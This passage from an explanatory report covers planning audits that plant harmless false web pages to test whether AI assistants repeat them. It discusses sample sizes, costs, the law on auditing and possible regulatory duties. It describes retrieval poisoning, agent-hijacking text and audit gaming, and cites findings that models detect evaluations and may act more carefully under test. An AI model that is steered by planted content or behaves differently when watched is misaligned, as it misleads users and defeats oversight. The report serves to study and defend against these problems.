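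8. Stopping rule: Collection ends on day 65 whatever the results, and nobody calculates a rate before then. If a news story exposes the audit, the auditors stop early and report the answers from before the story.

The rule on exclusions can change a result. *IatroBench* (2026) measures what language models leave out of medical answers. Its registered plan excluded empty answers and averaged the scores for each scenario. The researchers instead scored each answer separately and counted GPT-5.2's empty answers as harmful omissions. Under the registered rules, the test for harmful omissions was significant for five of the six models, but not for GPT-5.2.

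Auditors who expect to repeat the test can also register which later models will count. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered models from four companies in March 2026, before those models existed, so the choice of models could not depend on their results.

### Why 222 claims

The margin of error is widest when the true rate is 50 percent. For a margin of 5 percentage points in that worst case, the number of independent answers needed is

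1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384.

Because of clustering, the audit needs more than that. The table multiplies 384 by the design effect, using the correlation of 0.366 from the data-void experiment:

| Answers per claim | Design effect | Answers needed | Claims needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 384 | 384 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 666 | 222 |
| 9 | 3.93 | about 1,510 | 168 |
| Unlimited | | | 141 |

Going from three answers per claim to nine adds about 850 answers and reduces the number of claims needed by only 54. A fourth question about the napkin folders mostly retests whether the assistant finds and believes the same page, while a new claim tests another page. Repeats can add very little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by a language model carried only as much information as one or two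 independent ratings.

The claims also have to differ from one another. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small language model on sets of 100 maths problems. The standard deviation of the score across sets was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from only ten templates. An auditor who turned ten outlines into 222 rankings could get similarly unstable scores, so the drafters should use each activity only once and vary the pages.

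Claims from the same website could also be alike, which the table doesn't account for. Resampling whole sites would make the reported interval reflect this, and 37 sites should be enough. When Qiu resampled whole templates, the 95 percent intervals contained the true score 93 percent of the time with 20 templates and 97 percent with 50.

Repeats are more useful for finding out which claims an assistant tends to endorse. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) sets the number of repeats at four times the variance within questions divided by the variance between them. With a correlation of 0.366, that is 4 × 0.634 / 0.366, or about seven answers per claim. Żatuchin's company sells a product based on the method, and the first version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of repeats that turned out to rest on synthetic data. The rule is standard algebra and doesn't depend on those data.

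#### Per assistant or pooled

In this plan, the 222 claims and 666 answers are per assistant, for a total of 1,998 answers about published claims. The row with nine answers could instead describe a pooled audit, in which three assistants each answer three questions about 168 claims. The average of the three assistants would then have a margin of 5 points, but each assistant's own rate would have a margin of about 5.7 points.

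The 0.366 correlation pools answers from three assistants and three tones of question. Repeated answers from a single assistant are probably more alike. Guerra and colleagues report day-to-day stability that suggests a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6. At 0.6, the margin for each assistant would be 5.6 points instead of 5. Even if all three answers about a claim always matched, the margin would be 6.6 points, compared with 7.6 for 168 claims with nine answers each. Using more claims therefore also protects the auditor against a wrong guess about the correlation.

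### Labour and cost

Guerra and colleagues spent $1,080 on a study with 56 claims and 504 final answers. This plan has 4.5 times as many of both (252 claims and 2,268 answers, including the controls), which suggests a cost of about $4,900. Guerra and colleagues don't break down the $1,080, but it probably also covers their daily trial runs, so the estimate may be high. At an assumed $12 each, 37 web addresses would add about $440.

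Labour costs far more. Guerra and colleagues consider it difficult to go far beyond 56 claims, because people have to construct each one by hand. They don't report their hours, apart from three hour-long meetings to discuss 90 drafts. If all five researchers attended, that was 15 hours of work, or about 68 for 405 drafts. The other figures in this table are assumptions:

| Task | Basis | Hours |
|---|---|---|
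| Draft 405 claims | 20 minutes each | 135 |
| Review the drafts | Two people, 5 minutes each | 68 |
| Discuss the drafts | 4.5 times the data-void study | 68 |
| Prepare 222 pages | 15 minutes each | 56 |
| Collect answers | One hour a day for 65 days | 65 |
| Score 2,268 answers | Two people, one minute each | 76 |
| Register, analyse and clean up | | 80 |
| Total | | 548 |

At $40 an hour, the labour would cost about $22,000 and the whole audit about $27,000. Collecting nine answers per claim would not lower the cost. It would allow 54 fewer claims, saving about 71 hours of drafting, review, discussion and page preparation, but scoring the extra answers from three assistants would take about 85 hours.

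A language model could do much of the scoring, but people would have to check it first. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for deciding whether a model can replace human scorers, recommends at least 100 items, and its experiments used three human labels for each. Checking the model separately on each assistant's answers would take 900 human readings, or 15 hours. In an audit of this size, the hours saved may not be worth the uncertainty added by the model's mistakes.

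A newsroom that could accept a margin of 10 points would need only 56 published claims, the same number the data-void study planted. That would cut the drafting and scoring by about three-quarters.

### An invented set of results

Every number in this table is invented, and A, B and C do not stand for real products.

| INVENTED RESULTS | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
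| Answers about published claims | 666 | 666 | 666 |
| Endorsed the ranking | 180 (27%) | 93 (14%) | 40 (6%) |
| 95 percent interval | 22–32% | 10–18% | 3–9% |
| Repeated it with a warning | 40 (6%) | 80 (12%) | 33 (5%) |
| Did not repeat it | 446 (67%) | 493 (74%) | 593 (89%) |
| Endorsed in days 1–10, 11–20 and 21–30 | 15%, 32%, 35% | 8%, 16%, 18% | 4%, 7%, 8% |
| Claims endorsed at least once in three answers | 87 of 222 (39%) | 48 of 222 (22%) | 21 of 222 (9%) |
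| Endorsements of unpublished claims | 1 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 |

If these results were real, they would support the sentence on the left but not the headline on the right:

| Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|
| When asked neutral questions about invented contests, the free version of Assistant A presented a planted ranking as fact in 27 percent of its answers over the 30 days after publication (95 percent interval: 22 to 32 percent). | Assistant A gets a quarter of its answers from fake websites |

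The headline generalizes from answers about contests that only one web page describes to all of Assistant A's answers. "Assistant C is safe from fake pages" would be wrong too, because C endorsed a planted ranking in one answer out of 17. A reporter could write that A endorsed planted rankings more often than C, but not that A would also do worse on medical claims or on subjects with good sources.

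### A checklist for judging a published audit

- Did the auditors register the plan before the pages went online, and do they list every departure from it? *IatroBench* has a table that sets each registered test beside the analysis as run.
- How many different claims did they test? *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, has 225 items and 6,750 answers per model. Treating those answers as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.
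- What is the percentage a share of: all answers, answers that used a search, or answers that had already cited the page?
- Do the endorsements include answers that warned the reader?
- Did the auditors ask the same questions about claims they never published?
- Did they test the product that people use or only its API, and on what dates?
- Can readers see every question and answer, including those in which nothing went wrong?
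- Do the auditors sell a service that the result makes more attractive?

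## What the law protects and what regulators could require

A plan to collect 2,268 answers from three consumer assistants over 65 days depends on the companies leaving the auditors' accounts open and not suing. No law in the EU, the UK or the US gives outsiders a general right to test assistants in this way. EU law gives regulators and some researchers new powers over ChatGPT and Google Search, but it doesn't require OpenAI or Google to publish how often planted pages succeed.

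### What the companies' terms allow

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* forbid consumers from "automatically or programmatically extracting data or Output" and from bypassing usage limits. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid scraping and allow automated access only with an API key or explicit permission. OpenAI's *Business terms* let customers extract data only as the APIs permit. Google's general terms forbid automated access that ignores the machine-readable instructions on its pages, and those instructions bar most crawlers from its search results.

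These rules push auditors towards the API, whose answers can cite different sources from those on the website that people use. A script that types questions into ChatGPT's website and saves the answers breaches OpenAI's terms, but a person doing the same by hand probably doesn't, and the plan needs only about 35 questions a day on average. Each tester should use their own account, registered under their real name, because both companies forbid sharing login details and require accurate registration. An auditor can still invent a week of chats about gardening to test the assistant's memory.

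Two of Anthropic's clauses are harder to interpret. One forbids using the service "to deceive any person", which might apply to an auditor who asks Claude to write the planted pages. The other forbids conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to harm, "including reputational harms". Read literally, this second clause could forbid a fair audit with an embarrassing result. A clause like this can deter researchers even if the company never enforces it.

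The most likely penalty is a closed account. OpenAI lets users appeal, but auditors who lose their accounts in the third week can't later collect the data they missed.

### When breaking the terms is a crime

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. If a website's terms determine what access is authorised, a researcher who opens a fictitious account in breach of them could face prosecution.

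Christian Sandvig, who had set out the five designs for algorithm audits, challenged the law in court in 2016 with three other researchers and a journalism group. By 2020 only the claims of Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove remained. Both had worked on the 2013 audit of personalisation in Google Search. They planned to post fictitious jobs and job seekers, labelled as such, on hiring sites to see whether race or gender affected how the sites ranked candidates.

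In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that breaking a consumer website's terms is not, by itself, a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To violate the Act, a user has to bypass an "authentication gate", such as a password check. The judge reasoned that terms are long, change often and give people too little warning of criminal liability, and that criminalising breaches would turn each website "into its own criminal jurisdiction". Under this reading, an auditor who opens a free ChatGPT account and logs in with its password has not bypassed the gate.

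The protection is narrower than it sounds. ACLU of DC's *Sandvig v. Barr*, a case summary by the plaintiffs' lawyers, calls the ruling "just one judge's opinion". The judge dismissed the case as moot and did not decide whether a letter ordering a researcher to stop would make later visits unauthorised, or whether researchers may use false or borrowed business details to get past an access gate.

The following year the Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly, in *Van Buren v. United States*. The ACLU (2020) had urged it to do so in a brief on the value of online audit testing. The Court decided that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use the database. But it left open whether contracts and policies can limit access, or whether only technical barriers can.

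An auditor may be safe from prosecution and still lose a lawsuit for breach of contract. The data company hiQ persuaded an appeals court that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably did not violate the Act. But in 2022 another judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles, and hiQ then accepted a $500,000 judgment.

US copyright law also forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Google protects its results with SearchGuard, which uses JavaScript challenges and puzzles to block automated visitors. According to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026), a federal judge in July 2026 dismissed Google's case against SerpApi, which sells scraped search results. The judge found that SearchGuard does not protect copyrighted work in the way the law requires, but gave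 Google 21 days to try to revive some of its claims. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) describes similar claims that Reddit has brought against SerpApi and Perplexity. The dismissal of Google's case does not by itself establish that auditors may collect AI Overviews automatically.

### Safe harbours and flaw reports

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies make two commitments to outside researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow its disclosure rules, and would waive any terms that forbid the work. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend these researchers' accounts and would restore any that it suspended by mistake. The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts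 during public-interest research.

At the time, Meta and Anthropic each had sole discretion over who was acting in good faith. Under the proposal, the company would not have that sole discretion, and universities or nonprofits could approve researchers and give them traceable API keys.

The proposal only partly suits planted-page audits. It would let researchers keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, which an audit needs anyway. But researchers would have to avoid "harming user experience", and a planted page might give a real customer a false answer. A promise from OpenAI also can't bind the search engine that indexes the page or the company that hosts it. A safe harbour for this kind of audit would have to explicitly permit harmless invented claims, limit their number and set a date for removing them.

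*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and other colleagues, adds a proposed system for reporting flaws, with standard report forms, company programmes that accept reports of more than security bugs, and a way to pass each report to every company affected. The last idea suits planted pages, since one page can mislead several assistants.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, introduced a voluntary safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if someone else sues, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. HackerOne's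 legal chief, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the US Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith security researchers does not necessarily apply to all AI research. Testing whether ChatGPT presents an invented napkin-folding contest as real may not count as security research.

The companies' own programmes suit demonstrations better than audits. CyberScoop quotes Anthropic's disclosure policy as permitting only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. One screenshot might be enough for that, but measuring how often planted content manipulates an assistant takes hundreds of answers.

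In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) began to reward reports of safety problems, including text from a third party that hijacks an AI agent and makes it do something harmful. The attack has to work at least half the time. The programme doesn't list planted rankings that ChatGPT merely repeats, though OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. Even if the programme covered false answers, a 50 percent threshold would exclude serious weaknesses such as the one in the data-void experiment, where planted content appeared in 38 to 43 percent of ChatGPT's answers about pages on indexed sites. OpenAI's policy on security vulnerabilities also excludes made-up answers and refers people to other channels. Researchers therefore have places to send a report, but no clear permission to do the research itself.

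### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its strictest duties on search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Google Search and Microsoft's Bing have been in this group since April 2023. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first generative AI service to get such a designation (Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, so they do not yet apply as of early December 2026.

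Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, about three and a half times the DSA's threshold for designation. But ChatGPT answers many questions without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may still fall within the risk assessment as a "related system". If it doesn't, the assessment would cover a false claim that the model retrieves from the web but might not cover the same claim if the model learned it in training.

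#### Risk assessment

Article 34 requires the company to assess serious risks from its service every year, and before it launches features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include illegal content and harm to elections, public health, minors and fundamental rights, including consumer protection. The company must also analyse how "intentional manipulation" of the service affects these risks. This is the closest existing EU law comes to a rule on planted pages. Article 35 requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds.

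An invented hot-dog champion threatens none of these interests, but the weakness that lets a chatbot repeat that claim may also let through fake shops, false medical advice and election lies, which do threaten them. A regulator could therefore ask OpenAI or Google, as part of the evidence for its assessment, how often planted content succeeds. The Act does not set a maximum rate or prescribe a test.

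#### Independent audits

Under Article 37, the company must pay for an independent audit of its compliance every year. It must give the auditor the relevant data and access to its premises, and the auditor must not have sold it certain other services in the previous year. These auditors can see far more than an outsider. But the company chooses them, and they check whether it has met its legal duties, so they could reach a favourable opinion without planting any test pages.

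The public also gets the results late. Google's duties began in August 2023, and its first audit report came out in November 2024. On a similar timetable, OpenAI's first report would appear around April 2028, and the company may remove confidential information from the published version.

#### Researchers' access to data

Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. Paragraph 4 lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures taken against them. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. A university team could use this route to ask how many people put a given type of question to ChatGPT. Outsiders need that figure, along with tests of how often planted content changes the answers, to estimate how many people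 are exposed. Most newsrooms and GEO companies would not qualify.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, was among the first to try the new rules when it asked Google in 2025 for data on how AI Overviews affect traffic to other websites. Italy's media regulator later asked the Commission to assess AI Overviews and AI Mode under the DSA, according to Reuters' *Italy’s media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools* (2026). Both were concerned about news publishers and the variety of media. Nobody has yet publicly used the DSA to investigate planted pages.

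Paragraph 12 covers researchers' access to data that is already public on the service's interface, and it doesn't require them to be vetted. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect it to apply to ChatGPT. What counts as "public" is much less clear for a chatbot than for a social media post, because a chatbot's answer doesn't exist until someone asks for it, and then only that person sees it. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because X's terms kept eligible researchers from scraping public data. That decision suggests that contract terms can't override the right of access where it applies, but it doesn't suggest that researchers may use a script to question a chatbot.

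A company that breaks the DSA risks a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

### The AI Act

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can request access to the model through an API or to its source code. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

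These powers are strong but apply to the model, not to the search system that supplies its pages. Experts could give the model false pages through an API, but that would guarantee the pages' placement, as in SearchGEO. The Commission may also evaluate a model only when documents are not enough to establish compliance or when it is investigating systemic risks from the most capable models. A false restaurant ranking would not easily fit either category.

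The AI Act gives outside researchers no right of access like the one in Article 40 of the DSA, and it sets no general accuracy standard for chatbots. Its recitals leave models built into very large search engines mainly to the DSA's risk rules, unless significant risks appear that the DSA does not cover. The DSA is therefore the more useful law for dealing with planted pages, although so far it covers fewer products. When the Commission designated ChatGPT, it did not designate Claude, Perplexity or the Gemini app.

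### The UK, the US and China

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, told companies in 2024 that a chatbot that searches several websites can count as a search service under the Online Safety Act. The Act's duties for search services cover illegal content and material harmful to children, and most planted rankings are neither. UK consumer law has banned fake reviews since April 2025, with fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover, so it can apply to a business that pays for false praise. In October 2025, the competition regulator gained the power to set rules for Google's search business, including AI Overviews and AI Mode.

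In the UK, it is also a crime to send a message that the sender knows is false and intends to cause more than trivial psychological or physical harm to a likely audience, without a reasonable excuse. A planted claim about an invented food fair clearly falls outside this offence, which is another reason to keep planted claims harmless.

No US federal law requires AI search products to be accurate or to publish error rates, and California's law on frontier AI concerns catastrophic risks instead. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and its 2024 rule on reviews forbids a company from passing off a website it controls as an independent source of reviews for a category of products that includes its own. Some paid generative engine optimization (GEO) does this. The rule is less useful against a company that ranks itself first on its own blog under its own name,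 and assistants cite such blogs too.

In China, where the researchers bought their 13 posts for $14, rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI to take effective measures to make its output more accurate and reliable, but set no measurable target. Search companies must label paid results, but a GEO client pays the person who writes the posts, not the search company, so the label may never apply. The law against unfair competition fits better because it forbids false commercial promotion and some ways of helping others do it.

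In all three countries, the clearest rules apply to people who plant false commercial claims. Those rules do little to reveal which assistants repeat such claims or how often.

### Tests that a company cannot recognise

US housing law has long accepted undisclosed testing. The Justice Department has run its own paired tests since the early 1990s, and in *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982) the Supreme Court let a Black tester sue over false information that an apartment complex had no vacancies, even though she had never intended to rent there. The Court reasoned that the law gave her a right to truthful information whatever her reason for asking. Enforcement agencies can therefore use testers who hide their purpose, which matters because a landlord who knew about a test could behave well just while it lasted.

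Volkswagen cheated in a similar way with software. Researchers from West Virginia University measured the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens that had passed the official laboratory test. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen's software recognised the official test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running, and turned on the full emission controls only during the test.

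An AI company would have many similar clues, since an official test might come from a special API key, a university network or a group of new accounts that all ask one neutral question per chat. The results might be skewed even if the company doesn't cheat deliberately. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. If a model also answers more carefully when it suspects a test, the measured rate will be too low.

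The emissions case also offers a remedy. The researchers caught Volkswagen by testing the same cars in two settings, one of which the software couldn't recognise as a test. Regulators of AI assistants could require official tests and also run a smaller number through ordinary accounts.

### Six possible requirements

None of the following is a specific legal duty today, although regulators could use existing powers to ask for some of the information.

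#### Version records

Regulators could require a company to publish a dated entry whenever it changes its assistant's model, hidden instructions, search tools or routing, and to attach a version code to every answer. Auditors could then tell a change in the product from a change on the web, which they now need a set of reference questions to do. The AI Act already makes providers keep technical documents about their models, but users can't see those documents or tell which version answered their questions.

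This is probably the cheapest of the six, because any company that can undo a faulty update needs such records anyway. The company would have to decide how much detail to reveal, since a full description of a new filter could help people evade it. A code and a one-line category would be enough for most audits.

A company could make the record useless by logging hundreds of trivial edits, or by keeping the same model name while changing the rest of the system. The rule should therefore list the parts whose changes must be logged. Companies also test new versions on some users first, so a single public version number would be misleading unless each answer carried a code identifying the version that produced it.

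#### Research access that matches the consumer product

Regulators could require companies to give approved auditors automated access to the assistant that the public uses, with the same search system, hidden instructions and filters. Auditors could then run realistic tests without breaking the company's terms, and would no longer need to check whether an API gives the same results as the website. Longpre and colleagues proposed a "researcher API" along these lines.

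The company would have to build and maintain the route and pay for the computing. The main drawback of a special route is that it tells the company exactly which questions belong to a test, which is the problem the emissions case revealed.

Auditors can check for special treatment by sending a random share of the questions through ordinary accounts. With 100 independent answers from each route, they could detect a gap as large as 10 versus 30 percent, but detecting a 3-point gap would take thousands of answers.

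#### Retrieval logs for tested queries

For each test question, the company would give the auditor the rewritten searches, the pages returned, their order and the text that reached the model. The auditor could then calculate placement and endorsement for the same answers, without guessing why an answer left out the planted claim.

The log would be small, with about 45,000 entries if each of the 2,268 answers in the audit plan drew on 20 pages. Privacy is also easy to protect, because the auditor asked all the questions. Copyright and contracts with publishers are harder to deal with, but the company could provide page addresses, short extracts and a code that identifies the full text.

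A company might log only the pages that passed its last filter, so a page the filter removed would look as if the search had never found it. The rule should require a record from each stage. Auditors can check some entries against their own server logs and include a few harmless, true pages that the search system should find.

#### Secret test claims

A regulator could appoint auditors to plant harmless claims and question the assistants without telling the companies when or where. Unlike in a voluntary audit, the company couldn't prepare for the test, and a public body could repeat it every year with new claims under the same rules. The DSA lets the Commission appoint outside experts to help monitor very large search engines, so the Commission might be able to order such tests without a new law.

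One round of the plan for three assistants would cost about $27,000, so four rounds a year would cost about $108,000, plus the regulator's own staff. A more serious problem is that a public authority would be publishing falsehoods. It would need to follow the same limits on subjects, reach and duration as any careful auditor, and be required to reveal every claim afterwards. The appointment should also settle how company terms and Google's spam policy apply to the auditors, since neither clearly exempts them.

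Companies would try to identify the test sites. If every official page used the same template and host, a filter could block them without blocking marketers' pages. Using two teams that don't know each other's claims would make this harder. The regulator should choose and pay the teams. Under the DSA's present audits, the company chooses and pays its own auditor, which is a weakness.

#### Published rates with denominators

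Regulators could require companies to regularly publish how often their assistants endorsed content that the companies later identified as planted. Only the companies can measure this for real users' questions, so the figures would help estimate users' exposure to planted content, which no outside test can measure.

The obvious way for a company to game this rule is to choose a denominator that makes its rate look low. Suppose an assistant gives a million answers. It searches the web for 300,000 of them, retrieves a planted page for 2,000 and endorses the page's claim in 600. The company could report a rate of 0.06 percent of all answers, 0.2 percent of answers that used a search, or 30 percent of answers for which the assistant retrieved a planted page. The rule should require companies to report all three rates and the counts used to calculate them.

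A company could also look good by failing to notice planted pages. Auditors could check for this by secretly planting test claims. If the company's monitoring found 60 percent of its assistant's endorsements of those claims, and the company reported 600 endorsements of other people's planted content, the real number would be nearer 1,000. That figure is an estimate, because it assumes that test claims are as easy to spot as other planted claims.

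People would have to read a random sample of answers to find what the software missed. Estimating a rate of 0.2 percent to within 0.1 percentage points would require about 7,700 answers. If two readers each spent a minute on every answer, they would need about 256 hours combined, and longer if they had to research each claim.

#### Deadlines for correction

Regulators could require a company to stop its assistant from endorsing a false claim within a fixed time after someone reports it with evidence. A deadline would limit how long an error lasts, which one-off tests don't measure. If people keep asking at a steady rate, cutting the delay from 30 days to three prevents 90% of the false answers given after a report. Auditors could use dated reports and answers to measure how quickly each company acts.

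A clinic could report an accurate account of its failures as false, and a company facing a fine might remove it without much thought. A short deadline should therefore apply only to claims that can be shown to be invented, such as those about a nonexistent product or contest, and the publisher should be able to appeal. Disputed facts need more time. The short deadline also has to allow for stored copies, since assistants have cited planted articles for at least four days after the articles were deleted.

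The easiest way for a company to appear to fix a weakness is to block the reported page or the exact question. To detect this, an auditor could plant 100 similar claims and report a random half to the company. If the assistant's endorsement rate fell from 27 to 2 percent for the reported claims but stayed near 27 percent for the others, the company would have removed the examples without fixing the weakness. That would still help people who ask about the reported claims, so a regulator should count it as a correction but not as an improvement in the product's general resistance to planted claims.

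If a regulator could impose only two of the six, version records and secret tests would be the best choice. Records cost little and make every later audit easier to interpret, and secret tests produce a rate that doesn't depend on the company's honesty. Retrieval logs would come next, because they show where to fix the problem.

### The companies' objections

Companies can reasonably object that logs and version records expose trade secrets. A list of retrieved pages shows competitors and marketers what a search system favours. However, OpenAI already lets ChatGPT's users see such a record in their browsers. For more sensitive data, the DSA lets a company ask the regulator to amend a request that would reveal trade secrets or create a security risk, but the company has to propose another way to provide suitable data. The same approach would work for logs, and regulators could see details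 that the public can't.

One objection is that an attacker could misuse a safe harbour by posing as a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on conduct, so anyone who breaks the law or the disclosure rules loses it, and a company can still act against them. This is convincing for the promise not to sue, since a dishonest marketer would not wait for that promise before acting. It is less convincing for retrieval logs, which a GEO company would very much want. Logs should therefore cover only the auditor's own test questions and go to people without a commercial interest in the rankings, a condition the DSA already sets for vetted researchers.

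Cost is a weak objection to the tests when a company has tens of millions of users. It is a stronger objection to monitoring every answer or handling disputes within days, which a small search company might not be able to afford. The DSA's threshold of 45 million users is one way to decide which companies the requirements should cover. A small product can still do harm, but a regulator could test it from outside with secret claims, which would require almost no work from the company.
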